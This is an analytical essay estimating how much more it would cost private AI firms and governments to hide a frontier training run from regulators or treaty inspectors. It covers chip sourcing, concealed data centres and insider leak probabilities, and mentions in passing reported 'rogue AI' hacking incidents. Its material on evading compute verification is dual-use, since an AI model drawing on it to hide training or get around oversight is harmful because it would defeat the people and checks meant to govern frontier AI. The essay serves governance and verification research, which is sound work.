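# Why private AI firms and states face different costs for secretly training frontier models

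## What secret training means and which costs have to be counted

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Making one takes a training run, a computation so large that few organisations can pay for it. Since 2023 lawmakers have begun to regulate these runs, and a developer may have to notify a regulator or report the finished model's risks. Some researchers want governments to go further and ban the largest runs by treaty. Anyone who means to break such a rule has to hide the run, or at least its size. Hiding it makes the run more expensive and exposes the developer to heavy losses if somebody finds out. These costs differ greatly between private firms and states, so an estimate for one does not apply to the other.

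### What a training run consists of

During training, computers adjust a model's parameters (the numbers, often many billions, that determine its output) until the model predicts its training data well. At the frontier, this takes specialised chips, a site to house them and enough electricity to run and cool them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, defines large-scale use of computing as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months. Engineers have to prepare and monitor the run, and somebody has to pay for all this well before the model earns anything.

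Regulators usually measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations computers perform during training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, use this measure because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. For a common type of language model, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that this total is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

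For questions of secrecy a second formula in the guidelines is more useful, because it turns a legal threshold into physical objects:

C = N × T × H × U

Here C is the total in FLOP, N the number of chips, T the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that speed that the run achieves. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, serves as a common unit, so mixed stocks of chips are measured in "H100-equivalents" (H100e). Its peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. At that utilisation, one H100 performs about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 234,000 chip-days, or 2,600 chips for 90 days.

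Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, 2,600 chips cost roughly $80 million, and the 26,000 needed for 10^26 FLOP in the same time cost roughly $800 million. These sums overstate the hardware cost of a single run, since the chips remain usable afterwards. They also leave out the building, power, staff and much of the research. Under the Commission's rules, a developer need not count exploratory experiments that only produce lessons for its researchers, but it still has to pay for them and, if the project is secret, hide that spending too.

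### Lawful silence, a firm's breach and a state's breach

Firms can treat an unreleased model as an ordinary confidential matter, keeping it from competitors, customers and the press without breaking any rule. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe "internal deployment", in which a developer makes a system available only within its own organisation. They expect the most advanced systems to exist inside the companies first, and some never to be released. Commercial motives explain most of this secrecy. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a tentative forum post, adds that a company might also fear that disclosure would spur on its rivals or lead its government to slow it down or nationalise it.

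A covert run is a training run that the developer hides from an authority or treaty partner entitled to know about it. A declared run is the same training done openly and reported as the rules require.

The boundary between lawful silence and a breach is less sharp than those definitions suggest. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes models in research or prototyping before that point. Yet the European Commission dates a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and expects notice from developers who are training a model they intend to sell. The intention to sell therefore seems to matter a good deal, and outsiders cannot easily observe it. Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 US and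 EU legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A firm that relies on a narrow reading is taking a legal risk, even if it does not intend to deceive anyone.

Under *California SB 53* (2025), a model can be secret from the public but known to the state. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a new frontier model available to third parties. But a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. A firm could therefore keep a powerful model in-house for years and still comply, but it would break the law if it withheld the summaries or made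 a materially false statement about the risk that was not made in good faith.

A firm in breach has to hide from the regulator and, in practice, from anyone who might inform the regulator, which is a much larger group.

A state in breach is hiding its training from other governments. It will often have no domestic regulator to deceive, because AI laws tend to leave out national security. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company's project can also belong in this category if a government gives it state cover, meaning legal secrecy, funds, sites or protection. The authorities at home then know about the project, and it is being hidden from governments abroad. For costing purposes, such a run resembles a state's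 run more than a firm's, regardless of who owns the chips.

Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would have to rule out both undeclared work in data centres they know about and data centres they have never heard of. The distinction affects cost because a covert run in a known data centre needs no new buildings, while a developer that uses a secret one and also keeps a visible business going needs two of everything.

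### The thresholds that create something to hide

The table gives the main compute thresholds, with the number of H100s that would reach each one in 90 days on the Commission's assumptions.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | What applies above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | about 2,600 | Notice to the Commission; duties to assess and reduce risk | In force |
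| California SB 53 | 10^26 | about 26,000 | Public report at release; further duties for large developers | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | about 26,000 | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | Repealed in January 2025 |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, upper line | 10^24 | about 260 | Ban | Proposal only |
| Same draft, lower line | 10^22 | about 3 | Prior approval and monitoring | Proposal only |

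In the EU, a developer may have to notify the European Commission before training starts. The Act as consolidated in July 2026, shown on the Commission's *Article 51* page, still includes the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Under the text on the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must give notice within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate their chips in advance, the Commission tells them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts. A firm that meant to sell its model in Europe and hide the run would therefore be in breach at about the time the run began, possibly sooner, and would have to keep it secret from then on. The Commission may also designate a model it discovers as one with systemic risk, and it has had the power to fine since August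 2026.

SB 53 is narrower: it does not cap training or require developers to announce a run as such. It treats a model's loss of control as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident that year. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

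Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer to regulating training runs. It required developers to tell the federal government about training above 10^26 FLOP, including planned training. President Trump revoked it on returning to office.

None of these rules bans training a model, however large, but the draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China enforce this limit. The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities. (Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.) The training limit is low. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in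 January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A breach could take perhaps 260 chips worth $8 million, whereas a run above California's threshold needs a hundred times as much computing. Hiding a breach could still be expensive, because inspectors would track the chips themselves.

No international limit on AI training is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The United States and China set up a dialogue in September 2026, but the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for an exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents, and do not mention limits on training. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep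 humans in charge of military AI*). A deal to slow development is still only a recommendation from scholars such as Salib (2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). The state's side of the comparison is therefore partly hypothetical. A government can run a secret AI project today, but it has no training limit to violate, so evidence about the costs of a violation has to come from other kinds of secret programmes.

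### The inputs to an estimate

Anyone estimating whether a covert run would pay needs five quantities. (How they combine into a break-even premium, the point above which hiding is a losing choice, is a separate matter.)

- The cost multiple, k, is the cost of the covert run divided by the cost of the same run done openly. Suppose the open run costs $1 billion and the hidden one $1.6 billion. Then k is 1.6, and the secrecy premium, k minus 1, is 60%.
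- The cost of keeping people and accounts quiet covers staff, lenders, auditors and anyone else who could become an insider, meaning a person who knows enough to reveal the run. It grows with the number of insiders and the years of silence more than with the number of chips, which is a good reason to estimate it separately from k. Whoever does so has to take care not to count it in both places.
- The exposure probability, p, is the chance that the run is discovered before the actor has gained what it wanted. Discovery ten years later may not matter at all.
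- The exposure loss, L, is everything the actor loses because of discovery, from fines and lost contracts to sanctions or attack.
- The value of the hidden model is what the actor gains by having it, compared with the best it could have done within the rules.

The gain from secret training depends on what the firm could have done lawfully. If the rule only requires a report, the firm could have trained the same model and reported it. Hiding it only spares the firm oversight, some delay and perhaps the attention of rivals, and even a modest risk of discovery could outweigh that. If the rule bans the training run, the firm could lawfully have trained only a smaller model or none, so the whole advantage of the larger model counts as a gain from hiding. An estimate that treats the full value of a frontier model as the gain from evading a reporting requirement will make cheating look far more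 attractive than it is.

If a company and a government each carried out the same training run, using 26,000 H100s for 90 days, the calculation would be the same, but probably all five inputs would differ. The company has to buy or rent its chips and find a site with power, while a government may be able to requisition both. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists leaks by employees, visible energy demand and the constant need to raise capital among the obstacles for a company, and notes that governments can finance megaprojects once they are committed. The post offers little data and calls a secret breakthrough by a company "somewhat unlikely, but plausible", but each of these obstacles corresponds to a cost that a state could reduce.

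Companies and states also face different risks of discovery. A regulator can demand documents from a company, and the law may protect an employee who talks to that regulator. A state can make the same disclosure a crime, but it attracts scrutiny from foreign intelligence services. Baker and colleagues count these services among six possible layers of verification, though they say it is unclear how effective that layer is.

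Companies and states differ even more in what a secret model is worth to them and what they could lose if it were exposed. A company that sells access to its model has to show it to customers, which may give the secret away. It can avoid this only by using the model in-house. A military or an intelligence service can use a model for years without admitting that it exists. If the secret comes out, the company's owners can lose roughly what the company is worth. A state's losses have no such limit, since its rivals may respond with sanctions, a faster programme of their own or force. A government could well have a lower cost multiple than a company and still have more to lose from being caught.

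## Chips, sites and electricity: what a firm must buy and a state can command

A government can find land and electricity for a secret project more easily than a company can, but the site and its power make up only about a quarter of the physical cost of training. Chips account for the rest, and few governments can make them. Whether a state can hide a training run much more cheaply than a firm therefore depends mostly on where its chips come from and how long it can keep using them afterwards.

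### The cost of the open run

To find the cost multiple, one first needs the cost of the same run done openly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which presents a research group's database of large sites, puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware takes $30 billion of that, and the remaining $14 billion pays for land, buildings, labour, and electrical and cooling equipment. (One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes.)

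Chips wear out sooner than buildings, so these sums have to become yearly charges before anyone can compare them. In a separate cost model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI charges about 24% of the purchase price per year for servers and 13% for the facility, which covers both wear and the return that investors expect. Applied to the capital costs above, those rates give $7.2 billion a year for hardware and $1.8 billion for the site. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion, on Epoch's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71% of capacity and a 14% overhead for cooling and the like. Hardware is then about 75% of the total, the site 19% and electricity 6%. (Epoch's own total is slightly lower, at $8.5 billion, because it updated some prices. On that total, electricity comes to 7%.)

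The physical part of the cost multiple follows from these shares:

k_p = e × (0.75a + 0.19b + 0.06c)

Here a is the cost of a day's use of the chips in the covert run, divided by the same cost in the open run. b and c are the same ratio for the site and for electricity, and e is the amount of computing the covert run needs to produce an equally good model, divided by the amount the open run needs. If secrecy makes no difference, all four ratios and k_p equal 1. k_p excludes the cost of staff, lawyers and keeping people quiet.

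The cost of a secret run depends heavily on whether the chips are also used for other work. The chips for the run that reaches California's threshold, 26,000 H100s for 90 days, cost about $800 million. An open run bears only 90 days' worth of the yearly charge for them, or $47 million, and comes to roughly $63 million with the site and electricity. An actor that built a secret cluster for this one run and never used it again would spend about $1.2 billion, nearly twenty times as much. That is an extreme case, since nobody would willingly leave the chips idle, but it suggests that an estimator should ask what else the hidden chips can do before asking what they cost.

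### Chips

A developer that rents its chips would have to hide a secret training run from the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They have few alternatives at this scale, since Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A cloud company may not know what its customer is training, but it has the contract and the invoices, and it knows how many chips ran and for how long. Some of OpenAI's rivals depend less on outside suppliers. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own huge numbers of chips, and that SpaceX has its own data centres and rents out part of their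 capacity.

A firm that buys its chips deals with Nvidia, a handful of other designers and the companies that build their chips into servers. Those sellers sometimes check on the chips after the sale. In one case that Epoch AI took from press reports, a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. The order was for 2,400 H100s, close to the 2,600 that would reach the EU's threshold in 90 days.

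A developer that breaks the EU's notification rule or California's reporting rule still pays ordinary prices for chips, because those laws regulate models and their developers, not chip ownership. Black-market prices matter when a rule covers the chips themselves, as the draft treaty would and American export controls on China already do. China's grey market is therefore the best evidence for *a*. In 2026 an eight-chip server built on Nvidia's B300 cost about $1 million there and $550,000 in the United States, a ratio of about 1.8, according to industry sources in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports a price of more than $1.1 million for a similar system and says servers with the five-year-old A100 chip cost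 three times what they did in late 2025.

This ratio is unstable. In late 2025 the same B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China, or about $570,000 at the exchange rate in the Reuters report, against $500,000 in America, a premium of only about 15%. Then US prosecutors pursued a major smuggling scheme, and supply fell sharply while demand kept growing. An estimate based on the premium under weak enforcement will be too low when enforcement is strict, which is presumably when an actor would most want to know the premium.

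The price also excludes service and support, which Nvidia does not provide for diverted systems. Reselling these chips inside China is legal, so Chinese buyers are not breaking Chinese law, and the premium mostly pays for the risk that exporters and middlemen take. A firm that had to hide its purchase from its own government would probably pay more.

A government can requisition chips from companies on its territory or direct a domestic manufacturer to supply them. Requisitioning costs little cash, but it takes the chips away from other uses, and a cost estimate should include that loss. Almost no government has a domestic manufacturer it could direct. According to a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defending its draft treaty, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch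 company ASML alone makes the lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory. China is the main partial exception. Even there, only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have gained ground since, but Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market in the Reuters report.

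A state without a chip industry must buy chips abroad, much as a firm does, and its purchases leave similar traces. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and its defence industry. It also traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These quantities are tiny compared with what a frontier run needs, but outsiders could still find the records. US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they considered suspicious, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

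### Buildings, power and cooling

A firm that wants its own site has to buy or lease land, get building permits, and either apply to a utility for a grid connection or install its own generators, which also need permits. It orders transformers, backup power and chillers from specialist suppliers. None of these items is a large part of the bill. The broker Bernstein attributes about 6% of a data centre's capital cost to generators and turbines, 5% to transformers and 4% to cooling, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. But each one leaves a record with a supplier, a utility or a permit office, so these items can reveal more about a project than their share of the cost suggests.

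Epoch AI's database shows how much an outsider can learn from such files. Epoch's staff identify chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, use them to work out how much power a site can use, and check the result against permits and company disclosures. By late 2025 they had covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, around 15% of the world's total at the time.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e and 1.9 gigawatts of power, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, a hidden site with the 26,000 H100s in the example would need nearly 30 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes use. That is an ordinary industrial load, far below that of the gigawatt sites that attract attention. A cluster of 500,000 H100e would need about 550 megawatts, though more efficient chips would reduce this.

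A government can put the site on military land, order a state-owned utility to connect it and classify the paperwork. The savings are limited, since free electricity would lower k_p by at most 0.06 and a free site by at most 0.19, and neither is free if the land or power had another use. The main benefit is that planning files and grid applications never become public, which should reduce the exposure probability much more than the cost.

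China has gone furthest in directing such construction. Strider, a commercial intelligence firm, and SCSP, an American policy organisation, identified 856 entities involved in China's AI data centres (Strider and SCSP, 2025). At least 88 of them had documented ties to the military, the defence industry or US-sanctioned organisations. Strider sells this kind of research, so it has some interest in alarming findings. Still, the report counted more planned capacity than China's official targets, which suggests that state direction alone does not keep a building programme hidden.

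Foreign satellites can photograph a data centre without the host country's permission. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's site records, lists an Alibaba data centre in Hebei province with an estimated 213,000 H20 chips, a model that Nvidia developed for Chinese customers. Intelligence services can presumably learn more than a nonprofit can. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) states that frontier-scale data centres cannot be hidden, because of their footprint and power consumption. That is probably right for a single huge site above ground, but less certain for a smaller or buried one.

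Time and imported parts limit governments too. The sites in Epoch AI's database took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt after construction began. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) warns that even a US government project would depend on Chinese-made components with long lead times. A determined government could still build on an enormous scale. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that an American national project could bring forward the growth in training compute by about two years. But a project of that size would need the kind of sites that are easiest to find by satellite, so a state would have to keep a secret project much smaller.

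### Estimates of the physical multiple

The table applies the formula to five cases, with e set at 1. It uses the Chinese price ratio of 1.8 for black-market chips and a guess that a concealed site costs twice as much as an ordinary one. If the site cost three times as much, k_p would rise by only 0.19 in the two state cases.

| Case | a | b | c | k_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either actor uses chips and a site it already has | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
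| State with its own chips, concealed site | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| State paying black-market prices, concealed site | 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Firm paying ordinary prices, concealed site, chips busy half as much | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Firm paying black-market prices, concealed site, chips busy half as much | 3.6 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |

The firm's chips are used half as much because a hidden cluster cannot openly serve customers. OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users, so a firm that lost the second use might leave half its capacity idle. A military or intelligence service has its own secret work to run on that capacity. Without such work, a state with its own chips would also have a multiple of about 2.3 and no advantage over a firm paying ordinary prices.

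Hiding a training run adds nothing to the physical cost for a large developer that just fails to report it under today's laws. The developer's main risk is exposure through its staff, its accounts or its regulator. Spreading a run over many small sites to hide it is much more expensive. Rahman estimates from a simulation that a 10^25 FLOP run distributed this way costs about three times as much as a centralised one.

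### How much computing power can go missing

Chip prices matter only if chips are available, and the best-studied evidence on availability comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of computing power into China through 2025, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. That is about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's.

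Epoch AI calculated this figure in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced that number to account for errors and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles and added an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers, which gave about 700,000.

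Both routes have weaknesses. In the first, two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, and courts have yet to test most of the allegations. The detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and that range alone changes the estimate several-fold. The earlier estimates provide little independent support. CNAS estimated a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. But the ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI also took much of its grey-market method from CNAS.

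In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Its supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

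A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents would escape the monitoring in the institute's draft treaty. He offers no model for this guess and says nobody knows the true number.

These ranges overlap, but they do not confirm one another:

- Epoch AI counts chips that crossed a border against American law. Many buyers own them, often in lots of a few hundred, and most of those buyers are not hiding anything from the Chinese government. Only a fraction could end up in one secret cluster.
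- The AI Futures Project counts what one state could gather for one purpose while a rival watches for it. The rival may well have suspicions, since the estimate excludes only unambiguous evidence.
- The MIRI figure covers whatever inspectors fail to find anywhere, including pooled gaming chips, after a treaty has taken effect.

The smuggling figure also comes from a period of weak enforcement. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported cases were more than double the US export-control agency's yearly enforcement budget. Treaty partners who feared for their survival would spend far more on enforcement. But the smugglers were mostly private traders, and a government might be better organised. The 660,000 figure is evidence that controls can leak on this scale, but an estimate for a covert state project should not use it directly. The AI Futures range is closer to what such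 an estimate needs.

### The cost of being small

A covert project also gives up scale, which the AI Futures Project considers the strongest barrier. In its scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the world's 200 million. About half of the world total goes to AI research, so open research has some 200 times as much computing power as the hidden project. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo argues that a project this small could not overtake the open ones within a few years, though it might achieve a good deal over decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

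A firm training on hidden chips falls further behind as open sites grow. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A firm with 2,600 hidden chips would need 900 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and if the trend held, the largest open site would have about nineteen times as much computing power by then. Hidden chips also break down, and they are hard to replace once inspectors are watching the factories.

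Kokotajlo also responds to people who think a small cluster could go very far very fast. If 100,000 chips in a basement were enough for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), the open projects would get there sooner because they have many more chips. This is a good reply as long as the open projects can run at full speed, but a slowdown would limit them while the hidden project ignored the limits. The scenario addresses this by letting open computing power keep growing and restricting advances in algorithms, which, unlike chips, can leak to a covert project.

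The ratio of 200 to 1 also overstates the gap with any single rival. If five open developers shared the research chips equally, each would have 40 times as much computing power as the hidden project. If the hidden project had 2.8 million H100e, the top of the AI Futures range, each would have about 7 times as much.

In absolute terms, 500,000 H100e is a lot of compute. On the European Commission's assumptions, it could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, nearly thirty times the 6.6 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5. Even 10,000 H100e, the bottom of the MIRI range, would pass the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in under three days. Losing scale therefore doesn't stop an actor from breaking a rule, but it makes the breach less useful to one that wants to be ahead of others.

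For that reason it belongs with the value of the hidden model, not in the cost multiple, which compares two runs of the same size. How much to deduct depends on the rule. Under a reporting law, a firm that hides on a small cluster gives up the larger model it could have trained openly, and may lose more than it gains by avoiding the regulator. Under a deal like Plan A, a state gives up little by cheating but ends up with a model well behind the open ones. Under a treaty that halts all frontier training, a cheating state has no open projects to fall behind, so a few hundred thousand hidden chips could put it in the lead.

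## Company employees: whistleblowers, departures and leaks

A developer that hides a training run in its own data centre may pay nothing extra for chips or power, but it still needs people, and any of them may tell a regulator, a journalist or a new employer. The chance of a leak depends on how many people know, how long they must keep quiet and how willing each of them is to speak. Analysts can estimate the first two reasonably well, but they mostly have to guess the third, within some limits set by past cases.

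### How many people would know

Developers' own lists of contributors are a starting point for estimating how many people work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted the names for three models from 2023 and 2024 and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies marked 85, 222 and 712 of these people, respectively, as "core" contributors. The figures are now dated, and each company used its own criteria. OpenAI's list apparently leaves out the Microsoft staff who managed the computers.

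Who else would know about a breach depends on what kind it is. According to Baker and colleagues, a false statement about a declared training run involves the researchers who worked on the run and the executives and managers who ordered the deception. If a firm uses a known data centre for undeclared training, its operations staff may notice too. A secret data centre would also involve builders, maintenance crews, guards, chip and energy suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff.

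Many of these people would know about the run without knowing that it broke a rule. Unlike a compliance lawyer, an engineer who monitors a training run has no particular reason to see the firm's letters to the European Commission. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could interview employees, show them the firm's declarations and ask whether these match what they know. Without such interviews, someone who doesn't know about the breach is unlikely to report it. Counting every contributor as a fully informed insider therefore overstates the risk under a reporting law. It overstates the risk less under a ban on large runs, because anyone who knew the run's size would know it was illegal.

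AI agents are taking over some of the research, so fewer people need to know about a secret training run. Baker and colleagues expect that humans will still lead and oversee the work, and will still build and maintain data centres. Automation should therefore shrink research teams much more than data-centre crews, and add the most secrecy for a firm that trains in a data centre it already has. Baker and colleagues also suggest that developers could be required to train AI engineering agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A firm could remove that behaviour, but the people who did so would then be potential whistleblowers.

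### From headcount to probability

Suppose that each of N insiders has a chance q of revealing the run in any one year. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − q. If everyone decides independently, the chance that at least one of them reveals the run within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(NT)

The exponent NT is the number of person-years of silence the firm needs, which is 600 for 300 insiders over two years. If one insider in a thousand talks each year (q = 0.001), the chance of exposure is about 45%. If q is 0.0001, the chance is about 6%. The table shows other team sizes over the same two years.

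| Insiders | q = 0.00001 | q = 0.0001 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 6% | 45% |
| 1,250 | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |

With q = 0.001, if a secret site increased the number of insiders from 300 to 600, the chance of exposure would rise from 45% to 70%. If AI agents instead reduced the number of insiders from 300 to 50, the chance would fall to about 10%.

When groups have different values of q, the chance that nobody talks is the product of each group's chance of staying silent. If 20 managers and lawyers know about both the run and the breach, with q at 0.002, and 280 researchers know only about the run, with q at 0.0001, the chance of exposure over two years is about 13%. The managers and lawyers account for more than half of that risk.

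The result depends heavily on q, which nobody has measured for AI companies. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three secrets that came out: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each case, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then.

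| Case | People counted | Years | Yearly q |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

For 300 insiders and two years, the lowest of these values gives a 0.2% chance of exposure and the highest about 14%.

Grimes wanted to show that huge conspiracies fail even when their members are very good at keeping secrets, so he chose figures that make q as low as possible. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, though he acknowledges that far fewer people probably knew. The method spreads one exposure over everyone counted, so if only 300 people had known about PRISM, q would be about 0.0004, a hundred times higher. Multiplying the low figure by a realistic number of insiders at a company would be inconsistent, because the low figure comes from counting an entire staff.

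It is safer to estimate the chance of exposure without headcount. Grimes assumes that each secret had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it was exposed. On that assumption, the exposure rate was about 12% a year for the secrets that lasted six years and about 3% for the Tuskegee study. At those rates, the chance of exposure within two years is 21% and 5%, respectively.

A harder problem is that all three secrets were exposed, and nobody knows how many similar ones were kept (Hagen 2022, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*). If, for each secret that came out, nine others of the same size had lasted just as long without a leak, the true leak rates would be about a tenth of Grimes's. Hagen also doubts that anyone can generalise from three cases so unlike one another. Researchers published the Tuskegee results openly in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took extraordinary risks to reveal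 PRISM.

Hagen, following the philosopher M Dentith, also objects that the people who revealed these secrets had not been part of the conspiracies. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, discovered and exposed fraud in an FBI laboratory but had not taken part in it. For a covert training run, N should therefore include colleagues who are close enough to find out, even if they never worked on the project.

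Hagen also notes that many secrets only need to last until the plan succeeds, and that rumours and even confessions often change nothing. The first point applies equally to AI, so T should end when the actor has what it wanted. The second helps a company less than it helps a government, because a regulator that hears a rumour can demand documents without first convincing the public.

Grimes's equation also differs slightly from the one above. He calculates the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, 1 − (1 − q)^N, and treats it as the average number of leaks per year. For 300 insiders and a q of 0.001, this gives a 40% chance of a leak within two years, compared with 45% from the simpler formula. The gap widens for large groups, because his average can never exceed one leak a year. Under his equation, the chance of a leak takes at least about three years to reach 95%, however many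 people know the secret.

The original paper also contained an error. A critic in the magazine Little Atoms found by simulation that the equation failed whenever the number of conspirators changed. Some of Grimes's curves showed the cumulative probability of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed plot cannot become secret again. Five weeks after publication, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time. His main results did not change because they assumed a constant headcount. A company's headcount is rarely constant, so an estimate should use total person-years rather than the starting headcount multiplied by T.

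### Why insiders do not act independently

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently. In practice, colleagues share the same culture and fears, and they talk to each other.

Shared loyalty lowers the chance of exposure. Suppose nine firms in ten have staff who would never talk, and in the tenth each insider has a 1% chance of talking each year. The average q is still 0.001, but the loyal firms are never exposed and the tenth almost certainly is. The overall chance of exposure for 300 insiders over two years is therefore about 10%, not the 45% that the formula gives with the average q. An estimator who doesn't know which sort of firm it is should calculate the chance for each sort and then average the results, because using an average q in the formula gives too high an answer.

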